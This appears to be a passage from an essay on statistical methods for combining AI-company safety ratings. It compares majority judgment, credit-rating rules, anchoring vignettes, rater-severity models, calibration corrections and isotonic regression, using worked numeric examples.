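Only items with identical sets of grades stay tied. Suppose five reviewers grade three companies. The table compares majority judgment with two averages, one using FLI's grade points and one using classroom percentages (A = 95, B = 85, C = 75, D = 65, F = 30).

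| Company | Grades | Average in grade points | Average in percentages | Majority-grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | A, A, C, D, F | 2.2 | 72 | C |
| Y | C, C, C, C, D | 1.8 | 73 | C |
| Z | B, B, B, F, F | 1.8 | 63 | B |

Majority judgment puts Z first. To separate X and Y, we remove a C from each. X then has A, A, D and F, and the lower of the middle two is a D. Y has C, C, C and D, which gives a C, so Y comes second. Averaging puts X first in grade points but Y first in percentages. Majority judgment gives the same order under every coding, provided all the reviewers' letters are recoded the same way.

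Converting letter grades to points, as FLI does, also requires choosing how far apart the grades are. A D- is worth 0.7 points and an F is worth 0, so dropping from D- to F lowers the score about twice as much as any other one-step drop. That may be reasonable, but the letters alone don't justify it. Balinski and Laraki suspect that equal steps would be wrong too, because an extra point near the top of a scale often represents a bigger improvement than one in the middle.

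They choose the lower middle grade for panels with an even number of reviewers because it rewards consensus. If two reviewers give one company an A and an F and another company two Cs, the second company ranks higher.

Majority judgment is also harder to manipulate than an average. A reviewer can nearly always lower a company's average by giving it a worse grade. With the median, a reviewer whose grade is already below the company's final grade can't lower that final grade further. Balinski and Laraki prove that reviewers who only want the final grade to be as close as possible to their own opinion have no reason to misreport that opinion. Reviewers who want one company to finish above another may still have a reason, and no grading method of the kind they study can remove it entirely.

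The main objection to using the median for safety ratings is that it can hide a serious flaw that only a minority of reviewers noticed. Company Z comes first with a B although two of its five reviewers failed it, possibly because of such a flaw. The median can also change sharply when a panel is divided. If one of the three reviewers who gave Z a B changed it to an F, Z's majority-grade would fall from B to F, while its average would fall only from 1.8 to 1.2.

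Under majority judgment, adding an evaluator who prefers X to Y can also move Y ahead of X. Electowiki's *Majority Judgment* notes that the method can therefore fail the *participation criterion*, which rules out such reversals. Averaging always meets this criterion. Suppose X has an A, a B and an F, and Y has three Cs, so X leads with a median of B to Y's C. A fourth evaluator then gives X a D and Y an F. The lower middle grade is now D for X and C for Y, so Y takes the lead even though the new evaluator preferred X.

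Balinski and Laraki tested the method in 2006 at a wine competition near Bordeaux, where 60 judges, mostly in juries of five, tasted 1,247 wines. Judges usually awarded points for 14 attributes and added them up. Balinski and Laraki cite strong evidence that judges choose an overall grade first and then find points that add up to it. A reviewer who fills in a detailed rubric for AI companies could do the same. The judges preferred to choose one of five descriptions, from Excellent to Mediocre. A preliminary evaluation found that the majority-grade distinguished the wines correctly, but 97% of the grades fell on only three of the five levels, so the evaluation recommended a longer scale.

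FLI's thirteen grades allow finer distinctions. FLI keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, but we can apply the method to each company's six published domain grades from summer 2026, treating each domain as an evaluator. Anthropic gets a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Alibaba Cloud a D-, and the other four companies an F. After tie-breaks, the order matches FLI's except that Alibaba Cloud ranks above Z.ai, which FLI scored only 0.01 points higher.

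Anthropic's median grade of B- is higher than its official C+ because the median does not depend on how low its worst grade is. Its D+ for existential safety could fall to an F without changing the median. The median is therefore better for combining several opinions on one question than for combining grades on different questions.

### Several ratings for one bond

Financial institutions have combined letter grades in much this way for years. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, lets banks use credit rating agencies' grades to decide how much capital they must hold against a loan. Each band of ratings has a *risk weight*, and banks must hold more capital against loans with higher weights. For loans to companies, the current standard assigns 20% to ratings of AA- or better, 50% to the A band, 75% to BBB, 100% to BB and 150% to anything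 lower.

If one agency has rated the borrower, the bank uses the risk weight for that rating. With two ratings, the bank uses the higher weight. With three or more, it takes the two lowest weights and uses the higher of them.

| Example ratings | Risk weights (%) | Basel rule (%) | Weight of the majority-grade (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, BB | 50, 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A, BBB, BB | 50, 75, 100 | 75 | 75 |
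| AA, A, BBB, BB | 20, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 75 |
| AA, A, BBB, BB, B | 20, 50, 75, 100, 150 | 50 | 75 |

The Basel rule gives the same result as the majority-grade for up to three ratings. With four or more, it uses the second-best rating, however many agencies disagree with it, so it becomes more lenient as the number of ratings grows. The Committee tries to limit abuse by requiring banks to use their chosen agencies consistently and forbidding them to pick whichever rating is most convenient.

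Bloomberg's main US bond index uses the middle rating when Moody's, S&P and Fitch have all rated a bond, and the lower one when only two have. ICE's bond indices instead convert the letters to numbers, average them and convert the result back to a letter. A bond rated A, A and BB therefore counts as an A in Bloomberg's index but gets a lower rating in ICE's.

Under the Basel and Bloomberg rules, a borrower with two ratings can gain from a third but can't lose, because the middle of three ratings is never below the lower of the first two. If customers or regulators adopted such a rule for AI, developers would have the same incentive to seek a third evaluator. Requiring the same evaluators for every company would remove that incentive.

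These rules can treat S&P's BBB and Moody's Baa as the same grade because there is a record of which borrowers failed to pay. The Committee's guidance accompanying its Basel II standard gave supervisors reference rates for the share of borrowers that default within three years: 0.10% for AAA and AA, 0.25% for A, 1% for BBB, 7.5% for BB and 20% for B. Suppose a new agency awards stars, and over many years about 0.9% of its four-star borrowers default within three years. A supervisor can then treat four stars as roughly a BBB, whatever rubric the agency uses.

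AI safety ratings have no comparable record. Evaluators would have to agree on what event is equivalent to a default, and there are too few companies to estimate its frequency. If each of the nine companies in FLI's index had an independent 7.5% chance of causing a specified disaster within three years, the chance of seeing none would be about 50%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be 91%. Minor incidents are more common, but evaluators often learn of them from the companies themselves, and a careful company may report more of them.

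### What unknown thresholds do to grades

Without such a record, a C from one evaluator may be equivalent to a B from another. Morreau's *Grading in Groups* illustrates the problem with two examiners grading two job candidates, Jack and Jill. Mr Easy gives a B for 60% or more, while Ms Measly requires at least 85% for a B and gives a D for scores as high as 65%.

| Candidate | Mr Easy | Ms Measly | Average percentage |
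| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jack | 63% (B) | 88% (B) | 75.5 |
| Jill | 89% (B) | 64% (D) | 76.5 |

The examiners' average score is higher for Jill than for Jack, but anyone who saw only the letters would choose Jack, who has two Bs to Jill's B and D. Mr Easy thought Jill was much better, but his B covers such a wide range that he gave one to both.

Morreau calls a method *sound* if, given what is known about the graders' thresholds, its ranking is certain to match the one that their underlying judgements would produce. In one of his examples, two graders share known thresholds and a simple grade method is sound. If nothing is known about anyone's thresholds, the grades carry no more information than rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies again and no grade method that meets the theorem's conditions is sound.

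Most panels are somewhere in between. FLI's written standards and shared evidence probably bring its reviewers' thresholds closer together, but Morreau points out that definitions rely on words such as "very good", which people also interpret differently. Calibration meetings and worked examples can narrow the gaps further. A panel can also let the thresholds differ and correct for the differences afterwards.

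### Anchoring vignettes

In 2004 Gary King, Christopher Murray, Joshua Salomon and Ajay Tandon proposed a correction for surveys that compare countries. Respondents answer a question about themselves, then answer the same question about several invented people described in short passages called *anchoring vignettes*. In the researchers' data, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. Comparing each person's answer about themselves with their answers about the vignettes reversed that order.

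To use the method for company ratings, each evaluator would also grade the same J invented developers. Call one evaluator's grades for them z₁ to z_J, from worst to best, and the same evaluator's grade for a real company y. The company's recoded grade C is

- C = 1 if y < z₁
- C = 2 if y = z₁
- C = 3 if z₁ < y < z₂
- C = 4 if y = z₂

and so on, up to C = 2J + 1 if y is above z_J.

Suppose Developer 1 publishes a vague safety policy and tests for dangerous capabilities only after release. Developer 2 tests before release against written limits, but its chief executive can waive the limits. Developer 3 also has an outside auditor check the tests, and its management can't waive the limits. Two evaluators grade these developers and two companies, X and Y. The recoded grades are in brackets.

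| Developer | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer 1 (invented) | F | C- |
| Developer 2 (invented) | D | B |
| Developer 3 (invented) | B | A |
| Company X | C (5) | A- (5) |
| Company Y | D (4) | C+ (3) |

The evaluators' letters for X are five grades apart, but both evaluators place it between Developers 2 and 3, so they agree about X. They do disagree about Y, which Evaluator 1 considers as good as Developer 2 and Evaluator 2 considers worse. A median can then combine the recoded grades, which keep an absolute meaning because a reader can look up what Developer 2 does.

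If an evaluator gives two vignettes the same grade, a company's recoded grade may be a range instead of a single number. For example, a company with the same grade as both Developer 1 and Developer 2 could have a recoded grade anywhere from 2 to 4.

The method makes two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that each evaluator grades real and invented cases by the same standard. This could fail if a reviewer is influenced by a real company's reputation, or fills the gaps in a short vignette with generous guesses. *Vignette equivalence* means that all evaluators see the same level of quality in each vignette. If a vignette describes a developer that released its model's weights, Mistral might regard the release as a safety benefit while other evaluators regard it as a danger. If evaluators rank the vignettes in different orders, they probably disagree about what safety is.

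Morreau objects to correcting votes this way in a political election, because changing someone's "Excellent" to a "Good" after the vote would be tampering. His objection is weaker for an expert panel whose members agree to the procedure in advance. FLI could add a few vignettes to the evidence it sends its reviewers. Unlike the seeded answers in English exams, vignettes don't need an agreed correct grade.

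### Estimating severity and thresholds from the data

Statistical models can estimate evaluators' thresholds from the grades themselves if the evaluators have graded enough of the same items. They assume that each item i has an unobserved quality θ_i and that evaluators perceive it with some error. In the *graded response model*, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, the probability that evaluator r gives item i grade k or higher is

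P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_r × (θ_i − b_rk)))

The threshold b_rk is the quality at which evaluator r has a 50% chance of giving grade k or higher. A strict evaluator has high thresholds. The number a_r describes how closely the evaluator's grades follow quality; as a_r approaches zero, the grades become unrelated to quality. Suppose a company's quality is 0.5 and a_r is 1 for two evaluators. If the lenient evaluator's threshold for a C is −0.5 and the strict evaluator's is 1, the company has a 73% chance of getting at least a C from the lenient evaluator and a 38% chance from the strict one.

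The *many-facet Rasch model*, which John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s for tests with human examiners, needs fewer parameters. In its simplest form, the relative chances of two neighbouring grades are

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_i − s_r − t_k

Here s_r is the evaluator's *severity*, and the t_k are the steps between grades, which are the same for all evaluators. A severe evaluator's thresholds are all higher by the same amount. The model can therefore correct for someone who is always one grade too harsh, but it needs separate steps for each evaluator to correct for someone who is reluctant to use the ends of the scale.

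These models need far more data than the 15 scores that FLI, SaferAI and the FMTI give their five shared companies. Since no evaluator gave two companies the same score, a graded response model with a_r fixed at 1 would have four thresholds for each evaluator and four free company qualities, 16 unknowns in all. It would also use only the three rankings and ignore the sizes of the gaps between scores, because free thresholds can fit any spacing.

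FLI's own panel is a better candidate. In summer 2026 its seven reviewers covered nine companies and six domains. If each company has a separate quality in each domain, the Rasch model has 71 free parameters, and giving every reviewer separate steps raises this to 137. The panel would produce 378 grades if every reviewer graded every company in every domain, but only 162 with three reviewers per domain. That might be enough to estimate each reviewer's severity but not each reviewer's full set of thresholds, especially as some grades are rarely or never used.

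Estimating even a reviewer's severity takes a fair number of grades. If the reviewer's grades typically vary by one step around the model's prediction, the standard error of the severity estimate is about 1/√n after n grades, even if everything else is known. With nine grades, the 95% margin is about ±0.65. If two neighbouring grades are equally likely under the model, changing the severity estimate within that margin puts the chance of the higher grade anywhere from 34% to 66%. With 54 grades, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%.

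There must also be some overlap in what the evaluators grade. If some of FLI's reviewers graded only governance and the others only existential safety, low grades for existential safety could mean that the companies are worse at it or that its reviewers are stricter, and no model could separate the two explanations. A few reviewers who graded both domains would provide a link. Without one, FLI's finding that existential safety is the industry's weakest domain could reflect stricter reviewers.

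Severity matters less for the order of the companies, because a severe reviewer lowers all their grades. Correcting for it would change which companies pass or fail more than which one ranks first.

### When different standards help

Differences between evaluators' thresholds make grades harder to combine, but Morreau (2019), in *Supergrading*, argues that they can also help a group rank items more finely. Suppose three people call each of four oxen "heavy" or "light". The oxen weigh 1,125, 875, 625 and 375 kilos, and the people draw the line at 1,000, 750 and 500 kilos. Each person can sort the oxen into only two groups. But from heaviest to lightest, the oxen get three, two, one and zero "heavy" verdicts, so counting the verdicts ranks all four.

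A *supergrade* is the list of grades an item gets from all the graders. One supergrade is higher than another if at least one grader's grade is higher and no grader's is lower. The graders can use different words and different numbers of grades. Morreau also describes a second group of graders, who share a three-grade scale and can each sort the oxen into three sets. This group does worse than the first, although its members are more able, because none of them can tell the two heaviest oxen apart.

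This is consistent with the example of Jack and Jill, where Mr Easy and Ms Measly disagreed about who was better, so no choice of thresholds could make both their underlying judgements correct. Supergrading assumes that every grader is accurate by their own standard and that all of them grade the same quality. Under these assumptions, if one grader places X above Y, then X is better and no other grader can place Y above X. A single reversed pair therefore shows that at least one of these assumptions is false.

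FLI, SaferAI and the FMTI rank three pairs of companies differently, so the assumptions don't hold for these evaluators. The supergrade order leaves such pairs unranked, so it is the same as the unanimous order. Morreau's result is about different thresholds for one quality and gives no reason to think that evaluators with different rubrics will rank companies better.

Two simulation studies allow for the mistakes real evaluators make even when they judge the same quality. *How common standards can diminish collective intelligence* (Morreau and Lyon, 2016) simulated doctors who graded how likely each of several diagnoses was. Each doctor's estimate was the true probability plus a random error, converted to a grade using that doctor's thresholds. The group chose the diagnosis with the highest median grade. Groups sometimes did worse after adopting common standards. The best standards could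 depend on the true probabilities, which the group doesn't know in advance.

Lyon and Morreau (2017), in *The Wisdom of Collective Grading*, similarly found that a simulated panel of risk experts did well even when its members understood the grades differently, and that coordinating their understanding could make the panel perform much worse. They also argue that soundness is too strong a requirement, since a method can be right most of the time without being certain to match the graders' underlying judgements.

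Common standards can make a combined ranking less accurate, as a small calculation shows. Suppose three evaluators judge companies on a 100-point quality scale, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 points. Each evaluator reports only a pass or a fail. The company with more passes ranks higher, and a coin toss settles ties. (With two grades, majority judgment gives the same ranking.) The table shows how often this method ranks the better of two companies first.

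| Qualities of the two companies | All three pass at 55 | Pass marks of 30, 55 and 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 and 50 | 83% | 70% |
| 85 and 75 | 53% | 70% |
| 35 and 25 | 53% | 70% |

A shared pass mark works best if it falls between the two companies. Otherwise both nearly always pass or both nearly always fail, and the evaluators do little better than a coin toss. Different pass marks lose some accuracy when a shared mark would have fallen between the companies, but gain more when it would have been too low or too high to separate them. They are therefore useful when nobody knows where the important differences will be.

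Much of this advantage depends on the grades being coarse. If all three evaluators used four grades with shared thresholds at 30, 55 and 80, they would do about as well on every pair as they did on the first pair with the shared pass mark. FLI's scale already has thirteen grades, so encouraging its reviewers to use different standards would probably not improve its ranking much.

It would also make the grades harder to interpret. The three people at the fair can rank the oxen without knowing anyone's cutoffs, but they can't tell from the ranking whether the second ox weighs the 800 kilos a buyer needs. Similarly, a company with two passes and one fail has met two standards, but the result doesn't show whether it is safe enough unless someone knows what those standards are.

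## What is lost by discarding the scores

In FLI's winter 2025 scores, xAI is ahead of Meta by 0.07 grade points and Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta by 0.98. A ranking shows only that both are ahead. Rank methods discard the size of these gaps because nobody knows what a gap on one evaluator's scale corresponds to on another's. Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that, at least in theory, scores can contain useful information beyond their order even when the evaluators' calibration is unknown. Many researchers believe they can't, and the paper quotes several statements of this belief, one of which calls a lone rating of 7 out of 10 "potentially useless".

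### A rule that beats guessing

Suppose we have two items of unknown quality and two evaluators. A coin toss decides which evaluator rates which item. Each evaluator turns quality into a score with its own function, f₁ or f₂, which can be any function that gives a better item a higher score. An adversary who knows our decision rule may choose both functions and both qualities before the coin toss. We then see the two scores and have to name the better item.

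Neither evaluator has compared the items, so a rule that uses only rankings has to guess and is right half the time. Picking the item with the higher score doesn't reliably improve on this. If evaluator 2 is so lenient that its score is always higher, we always pick evaluator 2's item, which the coin toss makes the better one half the time. Wang and Shah prove that every other deterministic rule also fails to beat guessing for some choice of functions.

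Their own rule is random. Given scores y₁ and y₂, it picks the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(|y₁ − y₂|)) / 2

and otherwise picks the other item. Here w can be any function that rises with the gap between the scores and stays between 0 and 1. The larger the gap, the more likely the rule is to follow it.

Wang and Shah, in their slides for *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, work through a case with scores between 0 and 1, in which w is simply the gap itself:

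| Item | Score if evaluator 1 rates it | Score if evaluator 2 rates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (worse) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B (better) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If evaluator 1 rates A and evaluator 2 rates B, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9. The gap is 0.8, so the rule picks B with probability 0.9. If the evaluators swap items, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.3. A now scores higher even though B is better, but the gap is only 0.2, so the rule still picks B with probability 0.4. On average across the two assignments, the rule is right 65% of the time.

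To see why this always works, call the better item's score minus the other item's score its lead. There is one lead for each outcome of the coin toss:

- lead₁ = f₁(better) − f₂(worse)
- lead₂ = f₂(better) − f₁(worse)

The two leads sum to [f₁(better) − f₁(worse)] + [f₂(better) − f₂(worse)]. Both brackets are positive, because each evaluator would score the better item higher. So if the better item trails after one outcome, it leads by more after the other. The rule picks the higher-scored item more often when the gap is large, so the helpful outcome raises the chance of being right by more than the misleading one lowers it. When w is the gap itself, that chance is 1/2 + (lead₁ + lead₂)/4. In the example the leads are 0.8 and −0.2, which gives 0.65.

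### Two envelopes

The argument is closely related to a well-known puzzle. Someone seals two different numbers in envelopes, and you open one at random and have to say whether its number is the larger. Thomas Cover described a strategy in 1987 that does better than guessing. You draw a random number Z from a distribution that covers all possible values, and say that your number is the larger if it exceeds Z. You are right half the time if Z is above both numbers or below both, and always right if Z falls between them.

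In the rating problem, the numbers in the envelopes are evaluator 1's score minus evaluator 2's score for each outcome of the coin toss. The larger number belongs to the outcome in which evaluator 1 has the better item, so deciding which item is better means deciding whether the difference we see is the larger of the two. In the example, the numbers are −0.8 and −0.2. Wang and Shah's rule amounts to drawing Z uniformly from −1 to 1. Z falls between the two numbers 30% of the time, and the rule is then always right. It is right in half of the remaining 70% of cases, which gives 65% overall, as before.

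Wang and Shah extend the result to larger groups in which half of the evaluators rate each item. They pair the evaluators, apply the rule to each pair and take a majority vote. Comparing the items' mean or median scores in this setting may be no better than guessing, however many evaluators take part. A similar method improves on using rankings alone when each evaluator scores only two items from a longer list.

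### Limits of the theorem

The gain over random guessing can be tiny. If each evaluator would score the better item only 0.01 higher, the rule is right 50.5% of the time, and an adversary can make the gain arbitrarily small.

The protection also reduces accuracy when evaluators are well calibrated. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, both evaluators reported the true quality, so picking the higher score was always right. Their random rule was wrong nearly 40% of the time. When one evaluator added a full point to every score, the random rule was wrong about 45% of the time, compared with 50% for picking the higher score.

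More importantly for safety ratings, the proof assumes that all evaluators judge the same quality. If they did, and made no random errors, they would never put two items in opposite orders. FLI, SaferAI and the FMTI put three of the ten pairs among their five shared companies in opposite orders. Wang and Shah also have a version of the proof that allows for random errors, but not one for evaluators who measure different things.

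The rule helps most with pairs that no evaluator has compared, such as IBM, which only the FMTI rates, and G42, which SaferAI rates and the FMTI doesn't. But companies weren't assigned to evaluators at random, so the guarantee doesn't apply to these pairs. The result disproves the general claim that badly calibrated scores add no information beyond their order, but it doesn't provide a usable way to combine these ratings.

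### Correcting strict and lenient evaluators

A more practical way to use the numbers is to assume that miscalibration has a simple form and remove it. The statistician Ronald Fisher developed the basic method in 1940 for crop trials. MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, apply it to panels whose members each assess only some of the items. The model is

score = v_i + b_k + error

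where v_i is the value of item i and b_k is evaluator k's bias, positive for a lenient evaluator and negative for a strict one. The method finds the values and biases that leave the smallest sum of squared errors, with the biases adding up to zero.

Suppose evaluator 1 gives X 70 and Y 60, while evaluator 2 gives Y 40 and Z 45. The plain averages are 70 for X, 50 for Y and 45 for Z. If the evaluators differ only in strictness, their scores for Y show that evaluator 2 is 20 points stricter, so the biases are +10 and −10. Correcting for them gives 60 for X, 50 for Y and 55 for Z, which moves Z ahead of Y. Rankings alone would also put Z ahead of Y, since evaluator 2 did, but they couldn't show that X is ahead of Z, because no evaluator rated both.

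MacKay and colleagues also ask evaluators to report an uncertainty σ with each score, chosen so that the right score has about a two-thirds chance of being within σ of the reported one. They weight each squared error by 1/σ², so a score with an uncertainty of 5 points counts nine times as much as one with an uncertainty of 15.

In a simulation with 3,000 items and 15 assessors, plain averages missed the true value by about 10 points on average when each item had two assessors. Reducing this error to 6 points took more than six assessors per item with plain averages, but only two or three with Fisher's correction. Adding the stated uncertainties removed about one more point. These are large improvements, but the simulated assessors had exactly the kind of bias that the method removes.

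### What happens with real reviewers

The evidence from real panels is much weaker. MacKay and colleagues adapted data from a university's research funding competition, where 11 assessors graded 43 proposals, with two assessors per proposal. The estimated biases were large. In Fisher's version, the strictest assessor graded 21 points below the panel's standard and the most lenient graded 15 points above it.

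The panel could fund ten proposals. Only five of the ten with the highest plain averages stayed in the top ten under calibration with confidence. The proposals' true quality is unknown, so the researchers compared how well the data supported each model, allowing for the extra parameters in the two corrections. Plain averaging did slightly better, but the results were close and depended on the starting assumptions. Each corrected value still had an estimated uncertainty of about 8 points, so only the top three proposals were reasonably certain of a place in the top ten.

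John Langford, who helped run the 2012 edition of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, wrote in a remark quoted by Wang and Shah that the organisers "experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful." This is an organiser's judgement and not a published experiment, but there are plausible reasons for it. Estimates of an evaluator's bias from a few papers are mostly noise, and an evaluator may be generous with one subject and harsh with another. MacKay and colleagues also warn that their method gives too much weight to evaluators who overstate their confidence.

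### How many items evaluators must share

One shared item is enough to link two evaluators mathematically, and a panel needs an unbroken chain of such links connecting all its evaluators. A useful estimate of bias requires many more shared items. With two assessors per item, each pair of assessors in the simulation would have shared about 29 items if the pairs were evenly spread, whereas a pair in the grant competition shared less than one proposal on average.

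FLI, SaferAI and the FMTI all rated five of the same companies. This links their ratings as strongly as five companies can, but five is a small number. The FMTI scored Anthropic 12 points higher than SaferAI did, OpenAI 2 higher, Google DeepMind 21 higher and Meta 10 higher, but xAI 2 lower. The average difference is 8.6 points. If we treat the companies as a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points, so these data don't even establish that SaferAI is stricter than the FMTI.

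If the differences kept varying this much, reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 15 shared companies, and reducing it to 3 would take about 37, but SaferAI rates only 12. Including FLI would be harder still, because its scale has different units, so the model would have to estimate a multiplier for it as well as a bias.

Even a precise estimate of the offset between two evaluators would not make their scores comparable if they measure different things. Subtracting 8.6 points from IBM's 95 on the FMTI would give it 86% on SaferAI's scale, where a company that combined the best provisions of all twelve frameworks would score only 51%. The adjusted score would use IBM's openness to rate a safety policy that nobody has assessed.

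For the five shared companies, this kind of correction would leave the order of their average scores unchanged, since every evaluator rated all five.

### Fitting scores to an agreed order

Hybrid methods take the order of the items from one source and the distances between them from another. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) combine people's comparisons with a computer model's scores. They assume that people compare items well but use numbers inconsistently, while a model uses one scale throughout but may have learned from poor data.

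The first stage combines the comparisons into a consensus ranking. It estimates how consistent each person is and gives more weight to the more consistent ones. The second stage changes the model's scores as little as possible to make them fit that ranking. It looks for the new scores that minimise

Σ_i (new score_i − model's score_i)²

subject to the consensus order, with ties allowed. Statisticians call this *isotonic regression*. A simple procedure solves it by going through the items in order and averaging any neighbours that are the wrong way round.

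Suppose the consensus order of four items, from worst to best, is W, X, Y, Z, and the model scores them 50, 40, 36 and 70:

| Step | W | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's scores | 50 | 40 | 36 | 70 |
| W is above X, so average the two | 45 | 45 | 36 | 70 |
| X is above Y, so average W, X and Y | 42 | 42 | 42 | 70 |

The squared changes add up to 64 + 4 + 36 = 104. Sorting the model's scores into the consensus order (36, 40, 50, 70) would also satisfy the constraint, but the squared changes would add up to 392. Isotonic regression ties the items it averages together and leaves the other items, like Z here, with the scores the model gave them.

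If the consensus order is correct and the procedure changes any scores, the new set of scores is closer to the truth than the old one, as measured by the sum of squared errors. Xie and colleagues show that the order is likely to be correct when there are many comparisons and the true differences between items are large relative to the errors.

Their first test used 490 documents of known reading difficulty and 12,728 comparisons by 624 people. The model's scores were deliberately noisy, with a mean squared error of 29.0. Fitting them to the consensus order produced hybrid scores with an error of about 8, whichever of seven methods produced the consensus. But scores estimated from the people's comparisons alone were nearly as good, with errors of 7.8 to 9.0, and for one method they were better than the hybrid scores. The hybrid order was closer to the true order than the model's own order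 was for only two methods, and further from it for three.

The second test is more relevant to the choice between scores and ranks. Three hundred people ranked 30 images by number of dots and estimated the numbers. A program counted the dots in damaged copies of the images. Fitting its counts to the people's consensus ranking reduced the mean squared error from 11.75 to between 9.6 and 9.8. For every kind of damage Xie and colleagues tried, using people's rankings worked better than using their numerical estimates. This supports the idea that people's rankings can be more reliable than their numerical estimates, though counting dots is much simpler than judging a safety policy.

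The method depends on a reasonable consensus. When Xie and colleagues reversed some of the judgements, the results worsened gradually at first. Beyond about 500 reversals, the method broke down and gave nearly all the items the same score.

Isotonic regression can also show how far each AI safety evaluator is from the combined order of the five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI). Each evaluator disagrees with that order on one pair, so a count of reversed pairs treats the three alike. The smallest changes that would remove the disagreements are quite different:

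| Evaluator | Pair that becomes a tie | Change to each score | Change in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLI | Meta and xAI, at 1.135 points | 0.035 points | 0.06 |
| SaferAI | Google DeepMind and Meta, at 20.5% | 0.5 percentage points | 0.07 |
| FMTI | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at 38 points | 3 points | 0.27 |

FLI and SaferAI would hardly have to change anything to match the combined order, while the FMTI's disagreement with it is about four times as large as theirs. Comparing the last column across evaluators assumes that their spreads are comparable, as using z-scores does. The small changes don't confirm that the combined order is right, because it comes from the same three ratings.

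### Raw scores and comparisons from an AI judge

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how simplifying scores changes the ranking based on them. An AI judge checked several answers to the same prompt against a list of criteria. It scored each answer on each criterion as the log probability it gave to "Yes" minus the log probability it gave to "No". The answers were then ranked by their average score across the criteria. The correct ranking ordered them by how many criteria each one actually met.

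Fan and colleagues compared five ways of treating the scores before averaging them. The raw treatment left the scores unchanged. The binary treatment kept only whether the judge leaned towards yes or no, and the third used the probability of a yes. The pairwise treatment kept only which answer did better on each criterion and estimated the answers' strengths from those results, much as rank methods do. Their own treatment clipped extreme scores at limits recalculated for each group of answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs each treatment ranked correctly, for two judges and two datasets.

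| Treatment | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 93.5 | 86.3 | 96.9 | 93.4 |
| Binary | 74.1 | 73.8 | 91.0 | 88.7 |
| Probability | 93.5 | 86.0 | 96.9 | 93.2 |
| Pairwise | 90.8 | 85.1 | 96.8 | 93.5 |
| Clipped | 94.4 | 86.3 | 97.0 | 94.0 |

Reducing every score to yes or no worsened results the most, partly because it left many answers tied. Keeping only the comparisons worsened them much less. It made almost no difference with Qwen3.6-27B, the more accurate judge. With Mistral-7B, it lowered results by 2.7 percentage points on one dataset and 1.2 on the other, perhaps because a weaker judge's raw scores show which of its verdicts are doubtful.

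Clipping was the best treatment in all four columns, but only by small margins. On a separate test portion of PointRubric, with Qwen3.6-27B and equal weights, raw scores put slightly more groups in exactly the right order (81.6% versus 81.0%).

Fan and colleagues also tried to correct the scores. The gap between the judge's average scores for answers that met a criterion and answers that didn't was much wider for some criteria than for others, which gave those criteria more influence. The researchers used the correct labels to rescale the scores so that this gap was the same for every criterion. Rescaling Mistral-7B's raw scores reduced the share of PointRubric groups in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 70.3%. It had also magnified the errors on criteria where the judge's scores barely separated good answers from bad ones, a risk that z-scores share.

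All these scores came from one judge applying different criteria, so the experiment doesn't directly test ways to combine ratings from separate organisations. But it shows that equalising influence can make a ranking worse even when the correction uses information no real evaluator would have.

### When to keep the numbers

Ranks are safer to combine than scores when evaluators designed their scales independently and share few items, as is true of FLI, SaferAI and the FMTI. With only five companies, estimating how the evaluators' scales relate would probably add more error than it removed.

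Corrected scores are the better choice when evaluators use one rubric and rate many of the same items, but some ratings are missing. FLI's panel comes closest to meeting these conditions. Two reviewers who both graded all nine companies in three domains would share 27 grades, about as many as pairs of assessors shared in MacKay and colleagues' simulation. If some reviewers skipped companies, an additive correction could remove much of the advantage that companies gain from being graded by lenient reviewers. FLI could test the correction by withholding some grades and comparing how well corrected and uncorrected scores predict them.

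Neither approach helps when the disagreement is about what safety is, as in Mistral's dispute with FLI over open models, or when every evaluator relies on the same misleading company reports.

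## Which safety decisions a combined ranking can support

A combined ranking can help a company choose an AI supplier, because the company is choosing between developers. A regulator deciding whether a developer may release a model needs to know whether the developer's precautions are good enough. A ranking can't establish this, because even the top-ranked developer's precautions could be inadequate.

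| Decision | What it needs | Is a combined ranking enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing between suppliers | An order of the candidates | Yes, if at least one is acceptable |
| Choosing which developers to inspect first | A rough order, plus the harm each could do | Partly |
| Releasing or licensing a model, or stopping its training | A level | No |
| Setting an insurance premium in proportion to risk | Levels and the distances between them | No |
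| Following the industry over several years | A scale that stays fixed | No |

### Buying and inspecting

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) describe a purchase of this kind in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*. At a global bank, a panel of technical and business staff watched vendors demonstrate ten platforms for building AI agents. The panel scored each from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, such as planning, memory and explainability. The totals, out of 90, fell into three groups: five platforms with 61.7 to 69.2, three with 41.4 to 43.0, and two with 32.0 and 37.0.

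The researchers then tried two other sets of weights, one favouring governance and one favouring software developers' needs. Some platforms changed places within their group, but none moved to another group. Microsoft and Writer had tied at 63.0 under the original weights. Writer led by 63.7 to 61.1 with the developers' weights, while applying the governance weights to the published scores put Microsoft ahead by 64.4 to 62.2. The bank could defend a shortlist of the top five, but it had to decide what it wanted the platform for before choosing between Microsoft and Writer.

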